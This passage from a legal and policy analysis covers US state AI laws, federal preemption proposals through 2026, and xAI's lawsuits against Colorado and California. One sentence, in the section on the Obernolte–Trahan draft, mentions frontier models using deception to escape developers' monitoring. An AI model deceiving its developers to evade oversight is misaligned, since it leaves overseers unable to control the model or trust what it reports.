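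Weiser and Polis therefore agreed that Colorado's law was flawed and that a national standard would be valuable, but disagreed about what should happen while Congress was writing one. Weiser's position is more convincing, at least for frontier models, because a pause of several years is a long time in AI and the moratorium would not have required Congress to pass anything during it.

### The defense bill

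In November 2025 House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea of preempting state AI laws, which he wanted to do through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump supported him in a social media post on November 18. He complained that some states were trying to "embed DEI ideology into AI models" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion) and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes".

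Nobody had published the text by November 24, when Bullock's article first appeared, so it is impossible to tell exactly which laws it would have overridden. Bullock guessed that it would resemble the summer's moratorium. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, told Quinlan that it had nothing to do with defense and that technology companies were spending even more on lobbying.

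By this time California had enacted SB 53, which opponents of preemption could cite as a reasonable state law. In a letter of November 26, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called it a common-sense framework that protected the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers (Matsui, 2025). The letter suggests that the narrow design of frontier-safety laws helped in the federal debate over preemption, as it had in Sacramento. Congress again declined to act, and Trump turned to an executive order.

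### The executive order of December 2025

The order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), printed in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for acting against state AI laws: they create a patchwork of rules, they increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias within models", and they sometimes regulate beyond state borders. Its example of ideological bias is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law it names. The order warns that the ban might force AI models to give untrue answers to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups.

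The quotation leaves out the word "unlawful." The news article *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself* points out that Colorado's statute defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. Without that word, a reader might think Colorado forbade any difference between groups.

The order's complaint about false results is valid in some cases, but fewer than the order implies. For example, résumé software might mark down long career breaks and so give women lower scores. If people who took breaks do the job just as well, removing the penalty makes the scores more accurate. The complaint applies if breaks predict slightly worse performance, because removing the penalty then makes the scores somewhat less accurate. Even so, Colorado's definition covered only unlawful effects, and employment law generally allows practices that the job requires.

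A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. This one works through lawsuits, federal money and agency rules, and its instructions threaten the two kinds of state law in different ways:

| Instruction | Effect on discrimination laws | Effect on frontier-safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Exposed | Exposed |
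| The Commerce Department must list "onerous" laws, including those that alter truthful outputs or compel unconstitutional disclosures | Exposed on both grounds | Exposed on the second ground |
| States with listed laws must lose some broadband money, and agencies must consider similar conditions on other grants | Exposed if listed | Exposed if listed |
| The Federal Communications Commission must consider a disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws | Mostly unaffected, since these laws mainly concern decisions about people | Directly exposed |
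| The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides laws that alter truthful outputs | Directly exposed | Mostly unaffected |

The order's disclosure provisions could badly weaken frontier-safety laws, which consist largely of disclosure requirements, even though the only example the order names is a discrimination law. The order also directed White House advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI. These exemptions covered neither discrimination laws nor frontier-safety laws, though the advisers could add other topics.

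This is the clearest documented case of Colorado's law being used as an argument against state AI laws in general, but it is weaker evidence that the law caused the order. The administration had been criticizing AI regulation since early 2025, and its July AI Action Plan had already proposed withholding money from states with burdensome AI laws. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also cites California. It accuses both states of considering laws that would make companies "censor outputs and insert left-wing ideology in their programming". California's frontier-safety law does not require this, but the fact sheet does not distinguish between frontier-safety laws and algorithmic-discrimination laws.

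Colorado's leaders did not give in to the order. Weiser had written that threatening to withhold federal funds over the discrimination law was unlawful coercion, and he was prepared to sue. Polis still wanted a national framework, but he told Axios he was encouraged about Colorado's chances of getting the law right with a new bill in 2026 (*Colorado bucks Trump's AI order*). ARI said the order relied on a "flimsy and overly broad" reading of the Constitution's Commerce Clause.

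The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law. But a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and the government must prove that the law is invalid. A commentary published by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors overriding state AI laws, concluded that the administration was shifting its attention back to Congress.

### The White House framework of March 2026

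On March 20, 2026, the administration published its wish list for Congress, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a set of recommendations with no legal force, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains. The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and sets out three limits on what states may do:

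- States should not regulate AI development at all, because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.
- States should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI.
- States should not penalize developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law.

The first limit would remove the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which govern how developers plan for and report the risks of building frontier models. The framework proposes no equivalent federal duties. It recommends that Congress ensure national-security agencies understand what frontier models can do, partly by consulting developers, and that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. If a company found that its new model gave useful help with making a dangerous virus, no state could require it to publish a safety plan, and no new federal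 rule would either.

Laws on the use of AI would have a better chance of surviving. A state law that requires employers to notify applicants when software scores their résumés, but not when a person reads them, does burden the use of AI. It is unclear whether it does so "unduly." Just Security notes that the phrase has no established meaning in preemption law, so judges would have to define it. Requiring a posted notice looks easy to defend, while the yearly impact assessments in Colorado's old law would have been harder to justify. Civil-rights laws that apply to everyone would remain in force.

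The third limit would matter most for laws like SB 1047, which could have penalized a developer after someone used its model in an attack. It threatens SB 53 less, since that law penalizes companies for breaking their own plans and for failing to report. But it could weaken the part of Colorado's replacement law that confirms a software maker's liability when a customer's use of its product leads to discrimination.

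The framework does not mention Colorado, but the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, did. It wanted Congress to distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency", from "Colorado-style ideological mandates" (America First Policy Institute). This is a rare example of Colorado's law making other AI laws look better by comparison. Frontier-safety laws are mostly about transparency, so they would seem to count as acceptable protections, at least as a subject for federal rules. The White House instead distinguished between developing AI and using it, which put frontier-safety laws among those it wanted to override.

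Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft two days before the framework. It largely matched the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" in the group's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026).

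### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would override for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. In return, it would put most provisions of the state frontier-safety laws into federal law.

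*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize". It lists two other California laws under preemption. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other, which would be only partly preempted, requires watermarks on AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. The state provisions would lose their force in either case, and "federalize" only means that Congress would adopt something similar.

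The federal version would be stricter in some ways. Illinois's auditor only checks that a company follows its own safety framework. Under the draft, a federally licensed auditor would also assess every six months whether the framework is adequate, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In the virus example, this auditor could report that the company's plan allowed a dangerous release. Penalties would run up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that failed to publish a framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. The Forum cautions that state penalties could sometimes be higher, because the state laws do not clearly cap penalties for several violations in one day.

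Other protections would shrink. Developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, as they do in California, instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. They would no longer have to report a model that uses deception to escape their monitoring. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, whistleblowers could win double back pay, but only for reporting a violation of federal AI law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule would have to rely on other laws for protection.

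The act would hardly affect the 200-person company with the résumé software. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm McGuireWoods, says that most of the requirements will not apply to companies that only use AI. State laws on using and deploying AI would remain, as would general civil rights and employment laws. Colorado's requirements for notices and human review would therefore survive, along with Connecticut's hiring rules. The deployer duties in Colorado's 2024 law, which the state replaced three weeks before the draft came out, would probably have survived too.

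Duties on developers are less secure. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the same problem. A rule that makes a vendor hand over documentation when it sells hiring software arguably concerns deployment, while a rule that makes the vendor test for bias while training the model looks like regulation of development. Weiser once suggested moving impact assessments from Colorado's deployers to its developers. The federal ban might block a state that tried this to restore the preventive part of Colorado's old law.

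The same ambiguity could keep parts of the frontier-safety laws in force. SB 53 requires a report when a developer deploys a new model, and the draft protects state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, so California could argue that this duty regulates deployment. Trahan's office evidently expects the federal rules to replace the state ones, but a court would go by the statute's wording.

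The draft also faced political trouble. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for AI companies, and a House Democratic commission on AI criticized the draft as inadequate. Trahan had been heavily criticized over preemption even before she published it.

### The Senate talks and the bills of late 2026

By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would pair stricter federal rules with an override of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether the bill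 would override only state laws on frontier models or also those on hiring.

If Congress overrode only frontier-safety laws, a bill of this kind could protect the public better than state laws do, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois do not let officials block a dangerous release. A year earlier, Cruz had led the effort to suspend state AI laws without replacing them.

Bills proposed by early December did more to protect the states. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Trahan, who co-wrote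 the June draft.

Lawyers call a federal law a floor if states may go beyond it. Under a floor, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal deadline were 15 days. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would instead create a ceiling for three years, during which only the federal deadline would apply.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | State laws on using AI | State frontier-safety laws | Federal rules for frontier developers |
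|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years if specific to AI | Blocked for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Overridden if they "unduly burden" lawful uses | Overridden | No new safety duties |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Kept | Overridden for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unclear | Probably overridden | Duty of care; government may block a release |
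| Three bills, late 2026 | Stronger laws kept | Stronger laws kept | Evaluations; government may block a release |

Frontier-safety laws became more exposed to federal override than laws on AI use over the first half of 2026, and Colorado is probably not the main reason. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has usually overridden state technology laws to prevent a fragmented market, to restrain outlier states, or to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. Overriding Colorado's old law would serve the second purpose, while overriding frontier-safety laws would serve the third because they deal with weapons and cyberattacks. Frontier-safety laws also cover a handful of companies that sell the same models everywhere, which makes one national rule practical. These features made the laws easy to pass in the states, but they also make it easy for Congress to take over.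 Bullock, a critic of the moratorium, agrees that the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier development.

### Trading one kind of state law for federal rules on the other

Dean Ball had proposed an explicit trade in the fall of 2025, after working in the Trump administration. His draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would make the biggest AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on developers concerning algorithmic discrimination, algorithmic pricing, mental health or disclosure, if those duties affected how developers build, test or release models. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball called the transparency rules "as modest a cost to bear" as anyone could hope for in return for preemption.

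Under Ball's bill, Colorado could still require an employer to tell applicants about its résumé software and to check it for bias. It could not require the software's developer to test for bias before release, and developers' duties to prevent discrimination would disappear for three years. States would also lose many of their disclosure rules for frontier models, but the federal government would require similar disclosures.

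Ball's federal rules would cover some companies that state laws largely do not cover. They would apply to any developer that had spent $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, even if it sold nothing. Ball gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release no product until it has built a superintelligence. California's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a company with no customers.

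Bullock called the proposal thoughtful and a good starting point, but argued that Congress should override state laws only on the subjects its new rules cover. If Congress requires transparency and protects whistleblowers, for example, it could override state laws on those two subjects. Ball's proposal follows this principle on transparency, but it would also bar states from requiring developers to prevent discrimination, and a federal report about bioweapons does not help someone whom hiring software wrongly rejects. Ball answers that general civil-rights law and lawsuits would still protect that person, and that new rules are premature while the technology is changing so fast. That is a reasonable argument for pausing algorithmic-discrimination laws, but transparency rules for frontier AI are not a substitute for them.

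The trade makes more sense politically. Outside budget reconciliation, preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate, which by Bullock's count in November 2025 meant winning over seven Democrats. Republicans had to offer them something, and large developers had already accepted frontier transparency in California. Wanting to stop laws like Colorado's may have made some Republicans more willing to regulate frontier models.

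Safety groups have not readily accepted such a bargain. In June 2025 Haykel conceded for ARI that preemption "is not necessarily harmful" and could spare startups the cost of conflicting rules, but he objected that the moratorium offered no federal protections in return. A year later the Obernolte–Trahan draft offered such protections, and ARI still objected. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, and ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. By then three states had enacted frontier-safety laws or were about to, so preemption threatened protections that safety groups had already won.

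Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He argued that states already do more for child safety and consumers than the draft would. This is partly unfair, because the draft leaves most state laws on using AI in place. For example, a state could still require a chatbot company to warn children, though it might not be able to regulate how the company trains the chatbot. Carson's worry about new dangers is harder to answer. If a frontier model caused an unexpected kind of harm in the ban's second year, no state could respond with new rules on development until the ban expired.

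Civil-rights groups have mostly fought preemption as a whole rather than bargain over which state laws to give up. Walter described an opposition that also included state legislators, children's safety groups, consumer groups and supporters of states' rights. Such a coalition is easiest to hold together when a proposal threatens all its members, as the moratorium did. The Obernolte–Trahan draft largely spares laws on hiring and lending, so civil-rights groups have less at stake in defeating it than safety groups do. Under Ball's bill, civil-rights groups would have more at stake than safety groups.

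The bills of late 2026 avoid this conflict by letting both sides keep stronger state laws. But they drop what industry and many Republicans wanted most from a federal law, so their sponsors will have to win those votes another way.

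## The lawsuit against Colorado's law

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over Senate Bill 24-205. The Justice Department, which President Trump had directed by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court, joined the case on April 24. Colorado replaced the law within three weeks, which removed most of what xAI and the department objected to, and no court has ruled on their arguments. Opponents of frontier-safety laws could still reuse their argument that a state may not force an AI developer to publish statements about the risks of its products.

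### xAI's claims

xAI makes Grok, a general-purpose language model. The company has no offices in Colorado but has customers there, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that employers can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to process applications. Such uses would have made Grok a high-risk system, and xAI could have owed $20,000 for each violation.

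xAI's main argument under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, starts from how developers build a chatbot. They choose its training texts, reward some answers over others and write standing instructions for it. xAI considers these choices a form of expression, like designing a video game. It then argues that the duty of reasonable care would have forced it to make different choices. For example, one published method of reducing bias takes training text such as "he worked as an engineer" and adds "she worked as an engineer".

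xAI also argues that Colorado chose which speech to burden. The duty covered answers that affect hiring or lending but not those about protein folding, and the statute exempted efforts to increase diversity. A law that singles out speech by its content or viewpoint usually has to pass strict scrutiny, under which the state must prove that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal. xAI argues that Colorado could have relied on existing civil-rights laws instead.

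The claim that the law would have forced xAI to change Grok is the weakest part of this argument. The statute did not prescribe any answers, and a court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it made the required disclosures. xAI replies that a duty to describe its measures against bias implies a duty to take some. That is partly fair, since a developer that disclosed no measures would have invited an investigation. But even if a score that decides who gets an interview is speech, it is also part of a hiring decision, which states can regulate. Employers, for example, have been barred for decades from publishing job advertisements that say "men only."

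xAI also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because people must be able to tell what a law forbids. It asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes and when discrimination becomes "reasonably likely". Its best example is a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' names, law schools and grades. The statute counted "any content" used as a basis for a decision, so even this clerical task might have made the software high-risk. The objection to "reasonable care" is less convincing, because courts have applied that standard in accident cases for generations.

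Two further claims rest on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden trade with other states. The 2024 law protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so xAI said it could face penalties if an out-of-state clinic used Grok in a decision about a visiting Coloradan. It also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce, including the threat to American AI innovation, clearly exceeded its local benefits. As support, it cited Trump's executive order and criticism that Colorado's leaders had made to get the law amended, including Weiser's remark that it was "really problematic".

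### The Justice Department's equal-protection case

The federal government asked to join the lawsuit against Colorado's antidiscrimination law under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets it join an equal-protection case that it certifies as important to the public. Colorado did not oppose the request, and the court granted it the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

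Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the government made two claims under the Equal Protection Clause. One is that the law compelled discrimination. Suppose our 200-person company has 20 interview slots and its software picks 15 men and five women. The government argues that a company worried about liability would adjust the software until the numbers evened out. If the software then picked ten of each, five men would lose interviews because of their sex.

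Whether fixing the hiring software is sex discrimination depends on how the company does it. Removing an irrelevant penalty for long career breaks would get more women interviews without anyone's sex affecting their score. Adding points to every woman's score would be sex discrimination, and since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. Colorado's law did not require such adjustments.

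The government's argument about incentives is stronger. The law would have required a company to act on a risk of unlawful discrimination before any court had found the disparity unlawful, and a cautious company might have aimed for equal numbers. But ordinary employment law already creates much the same incentive. So if the theory succeeds, it could limit antidiscrimination rules far beyond Colorado, as Barnes & Thornburg warns.

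The government's second claim is that the law authorized discrimination by exempting AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI similarly claims that the exemption rewarded developers for building models that favor some groups. Both read the exemption too broadly. It covered only "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool". An employer could have used AI to advertise a job to more women, but the exemption did not mention favoring them once they had applied. Even so, the phrase about historical discrimination was legally risky, because the Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected general appeals to past discrimination as a reason to treat people differently by race.

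The Justice Department (2026) also made the innovation argument when it announced its intervention. One official, Brett Shumate, said success in the AI race depended on "removing barriers to innovation", and another, Harmeet Dhillon, accused Colorado of forcing companies to adopt "woke DEI ideology". However, the government's legal claims concern only equal protection.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter on AI and antidiscrimination law had already noted growing doubt that disparate-impact rules are constitutional. But in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law, while warning that they must not lead to racial quotas. A lower court would therefore have had trouble declaring all disparate-impact rules unconstitutional.

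Colorado has not presented its side in court. Its answer was due on June 12, but the court suspended that deadline, and the docket showed no answer by November 16. Weiser, who was running for governor, indicated soon after xAI sued that he would not enforce the law when it took effect, according to StateScoop (2026). Defending the law would have been awkward for him because he had spent two years asking legislators to change it.

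### The pause in enforcement

On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser. They pointed out that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The judge wrote that a pause would save everyone the cost of litigation, and he did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

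His order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, so it applies to Senate Bill 26-189. Once the attorney general adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but enforcement could start months later. If the attorney general adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28 to file. If the court then rules on April 28, violations through May 12 will never be punished. Any delay in adopting the rules extends the pause in enforcement.

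Lawyers disagree about which companies benefit from the order. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026) describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. But the order's text, as the Clearinghouse reproduces it, forbids enforcement and names no company, and Bloomberg Government also reported a general pause. On that reading, our 200-person company would benefit too. A rejected applicant could still sue it under older discrimination law, since the order restrains only the attorney general.

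### The case after the replacement law

Senate Bill 26-189 removed the lawsuit's main target, the duty of developers to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI can therefore hardly argue that this duty would force it to retrain Grok. The diversity exemption was an exception to the same duty, so it no longer has a purpose. The new act confirms that developers can be liable under existing discrimination law, but challenging that provision would amount to challenging the existing law.

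Vendors must still give their customers documentation that covers known limitations and risks, so xAI could continue to challenge forced disclosure. Its case would probably be weaker, because reporting a known problem takes less judgment than predicting "reasonably foreseeable" discrimination. xAI could also redirect its vagueness complaint to the phrase "materially influence".

xAI would also have to show that the new law applies to it. The act's exclusion for general chatbots does not protect those that companies market for consequential decisions, and xAI's complaint describes efforts to win customers who would use Grok in lending, insurance and housing decisions. If xAI markets Grok for those purposes, the law will probably cover it.

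The case has barely moved since April. As of mid-November, the docket listed no request for an injunction, and the only new entry since the pause concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. Enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). In November, voters elected Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, as the next attorney general, according to *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* (Law360). The suit names Weiser only in his official capacity, so Griswold will replace him as the defendant in January. She may defend the new law more firmly than he would have defended the old one.

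In July 2026, a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's old law after its repeal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

### Which theories could reach frontier-safety laws

The equal-protection theory could not apply to frontier-safety laws, because they do not regulate how AI affects protected groups. California's SB 53 addresses the risk that a model could help kill more than 50 people, regardless of which groups they belong to.

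SB 53 could be challenged as vague, but the objection is not strong, because the law defines catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds and a short list of dangers, and each company writes the safety framework it has to follow. A developer could still ask when a model's deception makes a catastrophe "materially" more likely.

The Commerce Clause claims would be stronger against some states' laws than others. According to xAI's complaint, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so California can argue more easily than New York or Illinois that it regulates development within its borders. But a company would need to show more than costs in other states, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that affected out-of-state farms.

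xAI's argument that a state may not make it change Grok would have suited SB 1047 better, since that bill could have kept a developer from releasing a dangerous model. SB 53 neither forbids a release nor tells companies how a model should answer. Taken to its limit, the argument would also require strict scrutiny of a rule that chatbots must refuse to help make biological weapons. Such a rule might well pass, because preventing mass deaths is a compelling goal, but the state would have to defend it under the hardest test.

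The main legal risk to frontier-safety laws comes from their disclosure requirements. SB 53 relied on disclosure, which made it easier to pass but more open to a claim of compelled speech.

### A published safety framework under the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts use three tests for required disclosures:

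- **Strict scrutiny** usually applies when the required speech is not commercial.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to much commercial speech. The rule must directly serve a substantial public interest without restricting or requiring much more speech than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the most lenient. A state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

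The third test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. xAI argues that the test covers only misleading advertisements. But in its complaint, xAI cites appeals-court decisions that upheld requirements for calorie counts and country-of-origin labels on meat as examples of factual disclosures. Neither requirement depended on anyone having published a misleading advertisement.

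A safety framework partly fits the *Zauderer* test. Suppose a developer writes that it tests whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus, and that it will not release the model if their success rate doubles. That is a factual statement about the company's own policy, and the state did not choose the threshold. SB 53 also requires a summary of the risk assessment for each new model. A statement that the model poses a low risk of catastrophe is a prediction, so a court is less likely to consider it purely factual.

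It is also unclear whether these documents are uncontroversial. Under the definition xAI cites, a disclosure is controversial if scientists dispute its truth in good faith or if it is part of a live political debate. Almost nobody disputes that help with a biological weapon is dangerous, but experts disagree about whether a model might escape human control, so a company might object more successfully to a required statement about that risk. Colorado's 2024 law was harder to defend on this point because its disclosures depended on what counts as discrimination, one of the most divisive questions in American politics.

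The greatest difficulty may be whether a safety framework is commercial speech. It does not offer anything for sale, and xAI argues that only speech proposing a transaction qualifies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), brought by X, which Musk also owned, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a state law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech. SB 53 similarly makes companies describe their internal policies. California could answer that the social media reports exposed opinions about what users should be allowed to say, while a safety framework deals with the physical danger of a product. The distinction is reasonable, but the Ninth Circuit would have to accept it.

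Even under strict scrutiny, SB 53 would be easier to defend than Colorado's law. xAI argued that Colorado did not need to require disclosures because developers and academics already publish research on bias, and because the state could test the models itself. Frontier developers also publish safety policies voluntarily, but they can stop. Officials could test a public chatbot, but not a model used only in-house unless the company gave them access. SB 53's incident reports are probably the easiest part to defend, because they go to the state and describe events that have already happened.

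### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The closest available test of these arguments is *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI's suit against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI filed the suit in a federal court in California in late 2025 (Simpson, 2026). The trial court denied a preliminary injunction against the law, and xAI's appeal was pending in the Ninth Circuit in late April 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues.

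The refusal to grant a preliminary injunction against AB 2013 is mildly encouraging for supporters of frontier-safety laws, because it shows that a company cannot automatically block an AI disclosure requirement by calling it compelled speech. But it does not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional. A company seeking a preliminary injunction must show both that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm, so a court can deny the injunction without ruling on free speech.

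In a separate case, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. xAI filed the challenge on July 27, 2026, five days before the law was due to take effect with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court denied an injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. The court did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and the company appealed.

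A Ninth Circuit decision on AB 2013 would matter more for SB 53 than anything the trial court in Colorado decides, because it would bind federal trial courts in California. If the Ninth Circuit upholds AB 2013 under the *Zauderer* test, California could use the decision to defend SB 53's safety frameworks. The decision would be less useful for defending risk assessments, which involve prediction, unlike the list of data sources AB 2013 requires. If the court applies strict scrutiny, as in *X Corp.*, SB 53 would be in more danger.

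The order of the lawsuits is evidence against the idea that the backlash to Colorado's law spread to other AI regulation. xAI challenged California's disclosure law in December 2025, more than three months before it sued Colorado, so its campaign against forced disclosure did not begin with the dispute over hiring software. The Justice Department did respond to Colorado's discrimination rules, but its equal-protection claims cannot apply to frontier-safety laws.

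## Wider evidence: bill counts, opinion polls, campaign spending and Europe

Any one state's record can have a local explanation. Governor Lamont did not want Connecticut to go first, and Scott Wiener wrote a lighter frontier-safety bill in California because Newsom had vetoed a stricter one. If the backlash against algorithmic-discrimination laws had turned Americans against AI regulation in general, states across the country should also be passing fewer AI laws, voters should be accepting the innovation argument, and politicians should be losing elections for regulating AI. The national evidence mostly shows the opposite. The main exception is in Republican states, where several frontier-safety bills failed or shrank in 2026, and the White House is a more likely cause than Colorado.

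### Counting AI bills

State legislators introduced almost twice as many AI bills in 2025 as in 2024, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. A smaller share became law (12%, down from 16%), but the number of new laws still rose by 45%.

These totals include many bills that would not normally be called regulation. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, they cover study committees, driverless cars and bills that protect a "right to compute". Of the 144 laws enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on government and 27 imposed no duties. Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

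The raw number of bills has nonetheless become an argument against state regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or consensus* quotes the White House AI adviser David Sacks, who cited 1,200 state bills, most of which never became law, while complaining that fifty states were going in fifty directions.

Other trackers count more narrowly. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) leaves out bills that mention AI only in passing and keeps those that could affect private companies. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* cites the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of private-sector bills. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts enacted laws. The figure for bills introduced in 2026 comes from *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by Engine, a group that speaks for startups.

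| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All AI-related bills, 2024 | 634 introduced, 99 enacted |
| MultiState | All AI-related bills, 2025 | 1,208 introduced, 144 enacted |
| IAPP | Private-sector AI bills, 2025 | 589 introduced |
| Gluck and colleagues | Bills that could affect private companies, 2025 | 210 introduced |
| Brennen | AI laws by July 1, 2025 | 121 enacted |
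| Brennen | AI laws by July 1, 2026 | 109 enacted |
| Engine | AI-related bills, 2026 sessions | More than 1,500 introduced |

The pace of new laws fell by a tenth in the first half of 2026, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Legislative calendars explain part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and ten of the states without a new law, including California, were still in session on July 1. But legislators had introduced even more bills than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said, according to Fortune (2026).

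### Discrimination bills and frontier-safety bills compared

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, MultiState predicted that broad bills like Colorado's would be the main subject of 2025. By October 2025 it had found 33 such bills, compared with a dozen frontier-safety bills in nine states. None of the 33 became law, but two of the frontier-safety bills did, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Two laws are a tiny sample, but the difference is suggestive, because two bills picked at random from those 45 would both be frontier-safety bills only about one time in 15. The result also depends on how the bills are classified. In November, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) put the number of bills with broad duties for deployers at only "about a dozen", presumably because it used a stricter definition. With 12 bills of each kind, two picked at random would both be frontier-safety bills about one time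 in four, so the outcome would not be surprising. In New York and some other states, legislators also introduce the same proposal separately in each chamber, so one proposal can count as two bills.

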